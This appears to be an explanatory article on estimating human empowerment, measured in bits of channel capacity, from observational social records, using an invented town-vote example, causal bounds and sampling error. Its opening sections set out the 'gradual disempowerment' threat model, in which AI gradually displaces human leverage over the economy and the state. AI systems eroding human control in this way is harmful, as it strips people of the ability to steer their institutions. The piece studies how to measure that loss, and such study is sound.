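# Estimating human empowerment from observational social data without a known dynamics model

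## What empowerment measures and how it is computed when the dynamics are known

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over its surroundings. It is the most information, in bits, that the agent's choice of action could carry into a later state of the world. If all of an agent's actions lead to the same result, its empowerment is zero. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinct results has one bit. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire proposed the measure in 2005 as an all-purpose motive for animals and robots. Early work mostly concerned simulated creatures on small grids.

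In principle, the definition of empowerment applies to people as well as robots. It could measure how much voters can influence their government's decisions, or how much consumers can influence what an economy produces. But calculating it requires knowing how the world would respond to every available action, including actions that nobody takes. The programmer of a grid world can look up these responses, but no complete record of them exists for a society. How far observational records and experiments can make up for this is an open question.

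Interest in measuring human influence has grown with the worry that AI could erode it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation even without a machine rebellion or a sudden jump in what machines can do. In their account, the economy, culture and the state now serve human wants tolerably well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, treasuries need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI comes to do the work more cheaply, these systems will stop needing people, and people will also find it harder to steer them, since workers have no leverage in a strike if nobody needs their labour.

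Kulveit and colleagues point out that wages have stayed near 60% of US output for over a century and that consumer spending makes up around 70%, which they take as signs of how much currently depends on human work and human wants. Their precedent for the loss of that dependence is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil money or similar income and can neglect its citizens. They argue that a healthy state may not be able to correct a drifting economy, because influence between the economy, culture and the state works for harmful ends as readily as for good ones (the tobacco industry spent decades shaping both law and culture). A rescue can also simply move the problem. If citizens live on the state's redistribution of AI profits, they have an income, but the state gains leverage over them.

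Nobody can yet check this forecast, but we can more easily study whether human influence is declining now. Kulveit and colleagues call for measuring the share of output that AI produces, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of legislation. Most of these are shares of activity, which are weak evidence about influence. A minister might draft every speech with AI without losing any influence. The public might also lose nearly all of its influence even if people still cast every ballot. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from displacement as an unsolved research question. They also propose measuring how effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes, which is closer to measuring influence itself, and empowerment might make that measure exact. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak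 and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give gradual disempowerment as one of their reasons for wanting a formal measure of power.

### The town vote as a channel

In an invented example, many towns each vote yes or no on a measure, and each town's council then decides whether to adopt it. Councils mostly follow the vote, adopting the measure with probability 0.9 after a yes and 0.2 after a no.

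This rule is a *channel*, which gives the probability of each outcome for each action. When the world moves from state to state, the same kind of rule is called a *transition model*, and it gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. "Dynamics" is a looser word for the transition model.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing the action tells an observer about the outcome, on average. Its formula is

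I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ],

where the sum runs over all actions a and outcomes s. Here p(a) is how often towns take action a, p(s|a) is the channel, and p(s) is how often outcome s occurs overall. The same number comes out as a difference of two uncertainties: how unsure the observer is about the council's decision before learning the vote, minus how unsure the observer still is afterwards. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty.

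Suppose half the towns vote yes. Councils then adopt the measure 55% of the time, and an observer who knows only this has 0.993 bits of uncertainty about a council's decision. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits after a yes vote and 0.722 bits after a no vote, which averages 0.595. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.397 bits. Now suppose 95% of towns vote yes. Councils adopt the measure 86.5% of the time, the initial uncertainty is 0.571 bits, and learning the vote reduces it to 0.482 bits on average, so the mutual information is about 0.089 bits. The councils follow the same rule in both cases, so the mutual information is lower only because the votes vary less.

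*Channel capacity* removes the dependence on voters' habits. It is the highest mutual information that anyone could reach by changing only how often towns take each action:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

For the councils, the maximum is at a yes share of 51.8%, slightly above half because the response to a yes is more predictable than the response to a no. The capacity is about 0.398 bits; it would be a full bit if councils always obeyed the vote. This corresponds to an effective number of distinguishable outcomes of 2 to the power 0.398, or about 1.3, where 1 means no influence and 2 means complete control.

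Empowerment is this capacity, for the channel from an agent's actions to later states of its world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), let the agent carry out a sequence of n actions starting at time t, written aₜⁿ, and take as the outcome the state of the agent's sensor n steps later, sₜ₊ₙ. Their formula is

E = max over p(aₜⁿ) of Σ p(sₜ₊ₙ|aₜⁿ) p(aₜⁿ) log₂ [ p(sₜ₊ₙ|aₜⁿ) / p(sₜ₊ₙ) ].

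When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stand still can reach 61 cells within five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. In the original version, the agent chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let the agent react to what has happened so far, which can raise empowerment but never lower it. Their version suits voters better, since voters see what the last council did before they vote again.

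Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, distinguish *potential empowerment*, which is the capacity (here 0.398), from *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information under a particular policy (here 0.089). Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, state formally that effective empowerment is at most potential empowerment. Potential empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, but not on the agent's policy (*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

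Potential empowerment seems the right kind to track for gradual disempowerment. If the councils' rule drifts from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5, and the towns split evenly, councils still adopt the measure 55% of the time. Turnout and the yes share may also hold steady, but capacity drops from 0.398 bits to about 0.007. This is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues describe as democratic processes that persist formally while meaning less and less. Capacity also counts influence that people hold in reserve. The chance of an uprising restrains a government even in years when nobody rises up, but effective empowerment would capture almost none of that influence because it depends on what people actually do.

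### Who acts, and what counts as the outcome

Applying the formula to a society requires choosing an agent, a set of actions and an outcome, and the resulting empowerment value, in bits, depends heavily on all three choices.

The agent in the example is a town. If it were a single voter, its empowerment would be much lower, because one ballot changes the town's result only in a near tie. Individuals' influence in bits does not add up to a group's influence in any simple way. *Voting power* (Diskin and Koppel, 2010) separates two quantities for an individual voter. "Control" is the average uncertainty about the result that remains once everybody else has voted. "Informativeness" is the average uncertainty that disappears when only this voter has voted. If three people always vote alike and decide by majority, each is perfectly informative, since one ballot reveals the result, but none has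 any control, since the other two have already settled it. Informativeness is a mutual information, so the example shows that mutual information can be large even when the voter has no influence.

Treating a town or an electorate as a single agent is also a problem because the maximum in the formula assumes a controller free to pick any mix of actions, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment*. Ten thousand residents don't choose their actions as one controller would, so the capacity of a group is what its members could do if they coordinated perfectly. It should also include only what the group's own actions bring about. This matters because, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains, a desirable state can stay within reach through somebody else's actions while the person's own actions matter less and less. A population that receives excellent public services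 from an automated state could be in that position.

Actions with identical effects add nothing to empowerment. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks evenly among them, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. The capacity is one bit, reached by choosing the last action half the time. Similarly, a ballot with 100 candidates, 99 of whom would govern identically, offers one bit of choice, but a voter picking at random would use only about 0.08 bits of it.

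Researchers have the most discretion in choosing the outcome, the part of the future state that counts. Engineers call this part the sensor, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents it as a matrix that selects the components the agent wants to control. Klyubin and colleagues show how much this choice matters by placing a box on their grid. If the agent can push the box and its sensor registers the box's position, five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. If the sensor omits the box's position, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box. Ji and colleagues, who trained agents in the survival game Crafter, counted only the agent's inventory as the outcome. Otherwise an agent could score well by precisely controlling its own hunger or health, for instance by learning to injure itself.

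In the town example, suppose the council's clerk records the result of each vote in the minutes, and the minutes count as part of the outcome. The capacity is then a full bit whatever the council decides, which makes it useless as a measure of self-government. Suppose instead that the outcome is whether a measure is carried out, and that an agency carries out 90% of adopted measures but also 10% of rejected ones. The capacity then falls from 0.398 bits to about 0.242, because every noisy link between vote and result loses some of the information. Defining the outcome as implementation rather than adoption by the council therefore reduces the measured influence by more than a third.

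Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv say in their companion paper *Empowerment* (2005) that an agent's control over an outcome counts only if the agent can perceive the outcome, directly or indirectly. In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this control does not count if the patient never perceives the result. This convention is sensible for robots but debatable for citizens, since a law may change their lives without their ever connecting it with how they voted. An analyst could reasonably treat the laws themselves as the outcome instead.

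Empowerment also depends on the state of the world. Suppose half the councils follow the rule above and the other half reverse it, adopting with probability 0.2 after a yes vote and 0.9 after a no vote. Across all councils, the adoption rate is then 55% after either vote, so the pooled channel has zero capacity. Yet each town has a capacity of 0.398 bits if it knows which kind of council it faces. Salge and colleagues give the general result that average empowerment with the state known is never lower than empowerment with all states pooled, and it can be much higher.

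The reversed councils also show that empowerment does not measure whether people get what they want. A town that votes sincerely under such a council will usually get the opposite of its wish, yet its capacity is the same 0.398 bits as its neighbour's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version for a related quantity, the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens. Scrambling which goal leads to which result leaves that quantity unchanged, while the chance of attaining any goal drops to zero. In their simulations of random one-step environments, the measures of influence and of attainment agreed on the best state about half the time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) credits empowerment with distinguishing control from luck without assuming anything about what people value, but uses it only as a sanity check, because a loss in bits does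 not measure how much people can still attain of what they themselves value.

This is a serious limitation, mainly for interpreting high values, which don't show whether anyone is getting what they want. Low values are still evidence of lost power, because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that people who can reliably attain many different goals must have correspondingly high empowerment, so long as the outcome variable covers those goals.

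As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of a real society's empowerment in bits. The closest work either studies a model or measures something else. *Controllability of the Voter Model* (2019) computes channel capacities between simulated voters who influence their neighbours, and finds that capacity falls with distance and noise. *Critical noise can make the minority candidate win* (2017) computes the mutual information between the popular majority and the majority in the US electoral college, also in a model, to measure how much information the intermediate stage loses. Diskin and Koppel designed their two quantities for use on actual political behaviour, but neither is a channel capacity.

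### Finding the capacity step by step

With two actions, a little calculus is enough to find the best mix. For larger problems, the standard tool is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which computes capacity when the channel is known. It starts from some mix of actions and repeatedly updates it. Salge and colleagues and Jung and colleagues both describe the algorithm.

For the current mix, work out how often each outcome occurs overall. Then, for each action, compute how far the outcomes after that action differ from the outcomes overall:

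d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ].

An observer who learns that an action with a large d was taken learns a lot about the result. The algorithm multiplies each action's share by 2 to the power d(a), rescales the shares so that they sum to one, and repeats. (Many textbooks use natural logarithms and powers of e, which gives the same shares.) The mutual information at any stage is the average of the d values, weighted by the current shares.

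We start from the recorded mix, in which 95% of towns vote yes, because the usual even mix is already so close to the best one for the councils that an update would change little. Overall adoption is then 0.865, close to the 0.9 that follows a yes, so d(yes) is only 0.008 bits, while d(no) is much larger at 1.631 bits. The multipliers are 1.006 for yes and 3.097 for no. The yes share becomes 0.95 × 1.006 = 0.955 and the no share becomes 0.05 × 3.097 = 0.155, which rescale to 0.861 and 0.139. This update raises the mutual information from 0.089 bits to 0.213.

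On the second pass, overall adoption is 0.802. The multipliers are 1.036 and 2.318, the yes share falls to 0.734, and the mutual information rises to 0.328 bits. A third pass raises it to 0.378 bits.

| Passes completed | Share voting yes | d(yes), bits | d(no), bits | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.008 | 1.631 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 1.213 | 0.213 |
| 2 | 0.734 | 0.149 | 0.819 | 0.328 |
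| 3 | 0.634 | 0.252 | 0.597 | 0.378 |
| Limit | 0.518 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

The process settles when both actions have the same d value, since there is then no reason to shift weight from one to the other. That shared value is the capacity. The shares in the table are used only to score the councils' rule. They aren't a prediction of how people will behave, and no town had to change its vote for the calculation.

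The algorithm takes the channel as given, so the channel must already describe how the action causally affects the outcome. Klyubin and colleagues remark that mutual information is symmetric between action and outcome and so carries no causal meaning, whereas capacity "requires complete control over X", the action. Salge and colleagues explain this in terms of *intervention*, commonly written do(action), which means setting an action from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The 0.9 and 0.2 must therefore be the adoption rates that would follow if someone set a town's vote to yes or to no. Observed rates can be used instead only if there is no *confounder* (something that influences both the vote and the council, such as local wealth) and the council's intentions do not influence the vote. The programmer of a grid world guarantees these conditions, but nobody guarantees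 them for election results.

Ordinary records may also lack variation in the actions. If 95% of towns vote yes, the mutual information in the records correctly measures how much those votes conveyed, but it is a poor estimate of how much votes could convey. The underestimate can get worse when actions come in sequences. Jung and colleagues describe a three-state world in which an agent always has two distinct options, but most long sequences of actions end in a trap. The effective number of outcomes is 1.14 with an even mix over all five-step sequences, compared with 2 with the best mix.

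Reweighting corrects this, as the table shows, provided the records are sufficient to estimate the response to the rare action accurately. If 95% of a thousand towns vote yes, the 0.2 must be estimated from the fifty that vote no. Chance alone could easily make the estimate 0.1, which gives a capacity of 0.53 bits, or 0.3, which gives 0.30 bits. If all thousand towns vote yes, the condition called *overlap* fails because the records contain no instance of a council's response to a no. The algorithm can't fix this, because it updates shares by multiplying them, and a share that starts at zero stays at zero.

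## What can be proved about influence from passive records

So far, the rates of 0.9 and 0.2 in the town example have stood for what councils would do if someone set a town's vote. An analyst who has only records knows only that councils adopted the measure in 90% of the towns that voted yes and 20% of the towns that voted no. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't close the gap between knowing these observed rates and knowing what councils would do if someone set the vote.

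### One table, two kinds of council

Suppose a thousand towns vote, 95% of them in favour, with these results:

| | Council adopts | Council rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town votes yes | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Town votes no | 10 | 40 | 50 |

One explanation is that councils mostly obey the voters. Switching a town's vote from yes to no would then cut the chance of adoption from 0.9 to 0.2, and the capacity would be 0.398 bits, as before.

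Another explanation is that every town has one large employer. In 950 towns the employer likes the measure, talks the residents into voting yes and lobbies the council, which adopts the measure 90% of the time. In the other 50 towns the employer dislikes it, the residents vote no, and the council adopts it 20% of the time. No council looks at the vote. This produces exactly the same table, but switching a town's vote would not change the council's decision. Councils would adopt the measure in 865 of the 1,000 towns whether every town voted yes or every town voted no, so the capacity is zero.

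The employer is a confounder, and data from ten million towns in the same proportions would still fit both explanations equally well. The problem is general. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) sorts causal questions into three levels: what an observer sees, what happens under intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently. Answers at a higher level determine those at lower levels, but the reverse rarely holds. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observational data do not fully determine the effects of interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) builds on this result.

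This problem is easy to miss in information theory because the field developed around telephone lines, where the sender chooses the input freely. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) points out that in a general causal network, confounders can create the association between input and output.

If the analyst has recorded the employer's stance, the problem may be soluble. The analyst can compare yes-voting and no-voting towns that have the same kind of employer, and then average over employers:

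p(adopt | do(yes)) = Σ p(w) p(adopt | yes, w),

where w is the employer's stance. If councils ignore the vote, this comparison will find no difference between yes and no towns within each group. But it needs overlap within each group. Some towns with a supportive employer must have voted no, and some with a hostile employer must have voted yes. No town in the example did either, so even a complete list of employers' stances wouldn't settle the matter. Both votes occur in the table as a whole, which can make overlap look better than it is.

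The comparison also works only if the analyst has recorded every confounder that matters. Ilse, Forré and colleagues (2021) note in *Combining Interventional and Observational Data Using Causal Reductions* that analysts typically can't test this assumption. The assumption is safest in simulations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) say in *Keep Your Options Open* that observational data can be enough to compute empowerment when, for example, an observer can see the whole state of the system at successive steps. That example doesn't extend to a town, because nobody can see its whole state.

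### The range that the records allow

Even with no information about confounders, the table limits what the channel could be. To find the limits for do(yes), we split the towns by how they actually voted. In the 95% that voted yes, setting the vote to yes changes nothing, so 90% of their councils adopt the measure. (This assumes that an imposed yes works like a voluntary one.) For the 5% that voted no, nobody knows what a yes would have done. Call their unknown adoption rate u. Then

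p(adopt | do(yes)) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × u = 0.855 + 0.05u.

Since u lies between 0 and 1, adoption under do(yes) lies between 0.855 and 0.905. For do(no) the known part is small and the unknown part is large. If v is the rate at which councils in yes-voting towns would have adopted the measure after a no,

p(adopt | do(no)) = 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × v = 0.01 + 0.95v,

which can be anything from 0.01 to 0.96. In general,

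p(a, s) ≤ p(s | do(a)) ≤ p(a, s) + 1 − p(a),

where p(a, s) is the share of all cases with action a and outcome s. The width of the interval is the share of cases in which nobody took the action.

Manski and Nagin published these limits for yes/no variables in 1998. Ilse and colleagues derive them for any finite set of actions by proving that one hidden confounder, with as many values as there are actions, can replace any collection of confounders and still reproduce the observed table and the effects of every intervention on the action. For the towns, a two-valued factor such as the employer's stance is enough. The table does not restrict u or v, so every pair of adoption rates within the two intervals is possible.

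The capacity can be anywhere from zero to about 0.73 bits. It is zero when the two rates are equal, as in the employer story, where both are 0.865, and highest when they are as far apart as possible, at 0.905 and 0.01. At this maximum, the confounder hides influence instead of creating a false appearance of it. Every council in a yes-voting town would have rejected the measure after a no vote, and every council in a no-voting town would have adopted it after a yes vote. The records contain none of these outcomes because each town voted only one way.

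Based on the records, the voters' capacity is therefore between 0 and 0.73 bits. A more even vote would narrow this range only a little. If half the towns had voted yes, with the same 90% and 20% adoption rates, the intervals would be 0.45 to 0.95 and 0.1 to 0.6, and the capacity could be between 0 and 0.62 bits. Good overlap makes rare responses easier to estimate, but it doesn't remove confounding.

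A passive table alone cannot prove that people have any influence. The overall adoption rate always lies inside the interval for every action, so all the actions could lead to that same rate. A table of yes/no votes and yes/no decisions also cannot prove that influence is negligible. Subtracting one interval from the other shows that the effect of a yes vote, compared with a no, could be as high as the share of towns where vote and decision agreed (here 0.895) or as low as minus the share where they disagreed (here −0.105). One of these shares is always at least a half, and an effect of 50 percentage points in either direction carries at least 0.19 bits. Any such table is therefore consistent with both zero and 0.19 bits of influence.

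The intervals are still useful for planning an experiment, because they show which action's effect the records leave uncertain. Ilse and colleagues give the example of a new drug. Nobody in the historical data has taken it, so those data already contain the outcome without treatment, and a trial doesn't need an untreated group. This halves the number of participants, provided the historical patients resemble the new ones and the aim isn't to compare the drug with a placebo. Likewise, an experiment on the towns should mostly set votes to no, because the records already determine the response to a yes to within five percentage points.

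### The same limit in bits

*Directed Information* (2026) describes the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* as a natural measure of the gap between observing and intervening. It has the same form as the quantity d(a) in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Here it compares the outcomes that follow an action in the records with the outcomes that would follow if someone set the action:

D(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s|do(a)) ].

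*Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung and Kang, 2026) proves that this divergence is at most −log₂ p(a), whatever the confounders are. The bound is −log₂ 0.95, or 0.07 bits, for the common yes vote and −log₂ 0.05, or 4.3 bits, for the rare no vote.

The proof follows from the interval above. The probability p(s|do(a)) is never smaller than p(a) × p(s|a), so the ratio inside the logarithm is never larger than 1/p(a), and the average of its logarithm can't exceed log₂ 1/p(a). Jung and Kang give a different proof, which explains where the bound comes from. Learning that a town voted no changes what an observer should believe about its hidden circumstances, and the divergence between the old and new beliefs about circumstances and vote together is exactly −log₂ p(no). The council's rule then turns circumstances into decisions. Passing two distributions through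 the same rule can't make them easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the two distributions of decisions is at most −log₂ p(no).

For a yes/no outcome, this theorem is weaker than the intervals. A divergence of 0.07 bits would allow adoption under do(yes) to be anywhere from about 0.78 to 0.97, while the intervals give 0.855 to 0.905. But the theorem gives a single number in bits for an outcome of any complexity, such as the full text of a budget. It also shows how little records can prove about the effects of sequences of actions, which empowerment usually involves. If a town votes on ten measures and each vote is an independent coin toss, any particular sequence of votes has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The limit on the divergence is then 10 bits, and it rises by one bit with each additional vote.

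Jung and Kang use the theorem to compute ranges for average outcomes, including outcomes with no upper limit. When they tested the approach on a partly simulated infant health dataset, hiding 20 of its 25 background variables, the ranges contained the true effects. But for truly unlimited outcomes the approach can't work without further assumptions. Suppose the outcome is how much a council spends. The 5% of towns that voted no might have spent any amount after a yes, so the average under do(yes) could be arbitrarily large, and the probability of the vote doesn't limit it.

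### What assumptions about the confounder add

An analyst may be willing to assume that confounding exists but is weak. *Approximate Causal Effect Identification under Weak Confounding* (Jiang, Wei and Kocaoglu, 2023) measures a confounder's strength by its entropy. The employer's stance, split 95 to 5, has an entropy of 0.286 bits.

The argument starts from what a council would do if its town voted yes. This disposition can be associated with the town's actual vote only through the confounder. The two can therefore share no more information than the confounder contains. Extreme values of u and v require the disposition and the actual vote to share a lot of information, so a low limit on the confounder's entropy rules out those values.

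We can use the same reasoning to determine when records prove that voters have some influence. If councils ignored the vote, the confounder would have to account for the entire association between votes and decisions, which is 0.089 bits in the table. A confounder with less entropy than that can't account for all of it, so voters must have some influence. For instance, if we assume the confounder has at most 0.05 bits of entropy, the intervals no longer meet and the voters' capacity must be at least 0.02 bits.

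| Assumption about confounders | Adoption under do(yes) | Adoption under do(no) | Capacity, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are none | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.398 |
| Entropy of at most 0.05 bits | 0.875 to 0.905 | 0.01 to 0.745 | 0.02 to 0.73 |
| No assumption | 0.855 to 0.905 | 0.01 to 0.96 | 0 to 0.73 |

But 0.05 bits is very little. A yes/no factor present in about one town in 180 has that much entropy, and the limit has to cover all the confounders together. Wealth, religion, local newspapers and party organisation would each exceed it many times over. Limits on entropy are more plausible in narrow settings. In a test on a standard car insurance dataset, Jiang and colleagues hid a variable that described the accident and had an entropy of 0.092 bits. The range for the probability of one size of property claim, given the price of the car, shrank from 0.196–0.996 to 0.699–0.996. They knew the entropy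 because they had hidden the variable themselves, whereas someone studying councils would have to guess it.

*Unconfoundedness as an Information Constraint* (Breunig, 2026) examines an assumption that sounds milder. Suppose the analyst has recorded some characteristics of each town, such as its region, and hidden factors make some councils keener on the measure than others. The assumption allows this keenness to be associated with the vote. It requires only that knowing the region does not make keenness more informative about the vote.

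Under some background conditions, the restriction turns out to be equivalent to a simple formula. The probability of each vote must be a product of two factors, one depending only on keenness and one only on region. We can take the regional factor to be the region's share of that vote. Now suppose that 95% of rural towns and 80% of urban towns vote yes. For a council of any given keenness, let g be the multiplier on the yes probability and k the multiplier on the no probability. The two probabilities must sum to one in both regions:

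0.95g + 0.05k = 1 and 0.80g + 0.20k = 1.

The only solution is g = k = 1, so keenness has no association with the vote within a region. For a yes/no action, the assumption therefore implies that there is no hidden confounding whenever the yes share differs between regions. With three or more actions, more kinds of hidden selection can satisfy the assumption, and ruling them out takes richer variation in the shares.

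Breunig presents this as a characterisation of the usual no-confounding assumption. It gives analysts another way to argue for that assumption, but not a way to check it. Records can show that vote shares differ between regions, but the restriction also concerns decisions that councils never had to make. Breunig also distinguishes the required variation from overlap. A region where every town votes yes has no overlap, yet it may supply the contrast with other regions that the proof needs.

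### Why partial experiments are still useful

Setting the votes of some towns at random would remove the confounding, because nothing about a town could then influence its assigned vote. Experimenters can seldom do more than vary one or two actions in a sample of places and record a crude measure of the result. Three properties of capacity ensure that even these limited experiments give valid lower bounds on it.

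Leaving out actions can only lower capacity. Residents might be able to strike, petition or protest as well as vote, while the experiment varies only the vote. Capacity is a maximum over all mixes of actions, and leaving out strikes restricts it to mixes in which strikes have a share of zero, so the result can't exceed the overall maximum. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* mentions a committee observer who has no vote but is likely to convince the members. An experiment on ballots alone would put this person's influence at zero, which is a correct lower bound but badly incomplete.

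Recording outcomes more coarsely can only lower capacity too. Let S be the full outcome, including the measure's wording and budget, and let T be the part that the experimenter records, such as whether the council adopted it. Since S determines T,

I(A; S) = I(A; T) + I(A; S | T).

The last term is the extra information that the unrecorded details give about the action, which is never negative. So I(A; T) is at most I(A; S) for every probability distribution over actions, and the maximum of I(A; T) is at most the maximum of I(A; S).

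Averaging over different contexts also gives a lower bound, though on a different quantity. Suppose councils come in several types, c, and the experimenter doesn't know which is which. The experiment then measures the average of their channels. Because the experimenter assigns votes at random, the vote contains no information about the type, and

I(A; S) ≤ I(A; S, C) = I(A; C) + I(A; S | C) = Σ p(c) I(A; S | c) ≤ Σ p(c) C(c),

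where C(c) is the capacity for councils of type c. This proves the result that Salge and colleagues state for pooled channels: the capacity of the averaged channel can't exceed the average of the separate capacities. Klyubin and colleagues require that the agent's actions have no effect on the context, so the type of council must be something that the vote doesn't change.

This last bound applies to the average capacity across contexts, not to each context. Suppose half the councils always obey the vote and the other half toss a coin. The averaged adoption rates are 0.75 after a yes and 0.25 after a no, which gives a capacity of 0.19 bits. The average of the separate capacities is 0.5 bits, so the bound holds. But voters facing a coin-tossing council have no influence, so the lower bound of 0.19 bits is false for them.

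An experimenter can use all three properties together. If randomly assigned actions raise adoption from 50% to 60% across a mixed sample of councils, people in those places have an average capacity of at least 0.007 bits, whatever other actions they could take and whatever other effects the experimenter didn't record. This assumes the two percentages are exact, since sampling error can push an estimated bound above the true capacity. Lower bounds are less helpful for detecting a decline, because a smaller effect in a repeat experiment ten years later might mean only that influence had moved from votes to petitions, or from whether councils adopt measures to how they word them.

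### One voter and the whole electorate

The easiest experiments vary what one person does while everyone else carries on as usual, so they do not show what people could achieve together.

In a town of 10,001 voters that decides by simple majority, one voter changes the result only if the other 10,000 split evenly. If each of the others votes by tossing a fair coin, the probability of an even split is about 0.008. Voting yes rather than no therefore raises the chance of a yes result from about 0.496 to 0.504, so the channel from one vote to the result has a capacity of about 0.000046 bits. The capacities for all 10,001 voters, each calculated this way, add up to about 0.46 bits. But if all the voters act together, they can produce either result with certainty, so their joint capacity is one bit.

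The sum of individual capacities is not a lower bound on the capacity of the group. Suppose a town splits 5,001 to 5,000, and each person's capacity is calculated with the others voting from fixed habits. Each of the 5,001 people on the winning side could reverse the result alone, so each has a capacity of one bit. Their capacities total 5,001 bits, but the electorate as a whole has a capacity of only one bit.

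Single-person experiments can also miss joint influence completely. Suppose one town's council decides on a measure by coin toss, while another's adopts it whenever the number of residents voting yes is odd. If the other residents vote by coin toss, one person's vote makes no difference to the adoption rate in either town, so experimenting on each resident separately would give the same results in both. Yet the residents' joint capacity is zero in the first town and one bit in the second. The odd-vote rule is unrealistic, but thresholds create the same difficulty. If a strike succeeds only when at least 800 of 1,000 workers join, and normally ten would, one worker's decision doesn't affect the outcome, even though the workers together can determine it.

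Treating the voters as fair coin tosses is a strong assumption. It underlies the Penrose–Banzhaf measure of voting power, which is a voter's probability of being able to change the result when nothing is known about the other voters' preferences. *Measuring a Priori Voting Power* (2023) extends the measure to systems in which people can delegate their votes. Small departures from fair coins can greatly reduce individual influence. If each of the other 10,000 voters has a 52% chance of voting yes, the probability of a tie falls from 1 in 125 to about 1 in 376,000, although the voters' joint capacity is still one bit.

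Voting records support the concern. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) examines LiquidFeedback, an online platform on which members of Germany's Pirate Party could delegate their votes to one another, which let some members cast many votes. The records showed how often each member held enough votes to decide a result. Neither of two standard theoretical indices, one of them Banzhaf's, came close to predicting this. Powerful members reversed the result in only about a third of the votes they could have decided. This figure was calculated by subtracting delegated votes from the count, which assumes that everyone else would have voted the same way.

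### When people behave differently

Calculating capacity assumes that the channel stays the same when people change their mix of actions. This may be false for the councils. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar objection to models of economic policy, now known as the Lucas critique. Relationships estimated under one policy reflect how people behaved under it, and they may no longer hold when the policy changes and people adapt.

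The towns in the table vote yes 95% of the time, but reaching the full capacity of 0.398 bits would require them to vote yes 51.8% of the time. Councils may respect a no vote now because it is rare and signals serious anger, and they might start to ignore no votes if these became routine. If the adoption rate after a no vote then rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the capacity would fall to 0.15 bits, so voters would lose influence by trying to use all 0.398 bits of it. Alternatively, councils that ignore an occasional no vote might give in once half the towns vote against them. If the adoption rate after a no vote fell to 0.05, the capacity would rise to 0.62 bits.

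Randomised experiments have this problem too. An experiment that sets the votes of fifty towns measures how councils respond when nearly all the other towns vote as usual, and it may be a poor guide to what would happen if every town changed its vote at once. Similarly, the response to a small test strike or boycott may differ greatly from the response to a mass movement. An analyst can look for places or periods in which "no" votes were already common and check whether councils responded to them in the same way. But towns that often vote "no", and their councils, probably differ from the rest in other ways, so this comparison is again open to confounding.

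## Estimating capacity from samples in laboratory data

Without confounding, an analyst could read the councils' response to a vote directly from the records, but would still have to estimate the capacity from a finite number of towns. Engineers and biologists also work from finite samples in the laboratory, but they can often choose the actions themselves and repeat them thousands of times. Their results therefore show roughly the best that anyone could hope for from social records.

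The direct method is to estimate each row of the channel by counting how often each outcome followed that row's action and dividing the counts by their total, then run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the estimated table as though it were the true one. Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha, in *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage*, did this for an anonymous remailer, a server that collects emails and forwards them together so that an observer cannot tell who is writing to whom. The action was the order in which three test messages entered the server, and the outcome was the order in which they left. There were six possible orders for entering and six for leaving, so the table had 36 cells.

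After 1,000 trials, the algorithm estimated a capacity of 0.023 bits. A perfect remailer has a capacity of zero, but its estimate in a test of this size would average about 0.018 bits by chance, so Chatzikokolakis and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of a leak. They prove that the estimate converges to the true capacity as the number of trials and the number of passes of the algorithm increase. Their rule of thumb is to run far more trials than the table has cells.

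### Spurious bits

Mutual information is never negative, so chance errors can't cancel out around zero. If actions have no effect, the rows of the true table are identical, but the rows of the estimated table differ slightly by luck, and every difference counts as information. With r actions, c outcomes and N records, the average excess is approximately

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

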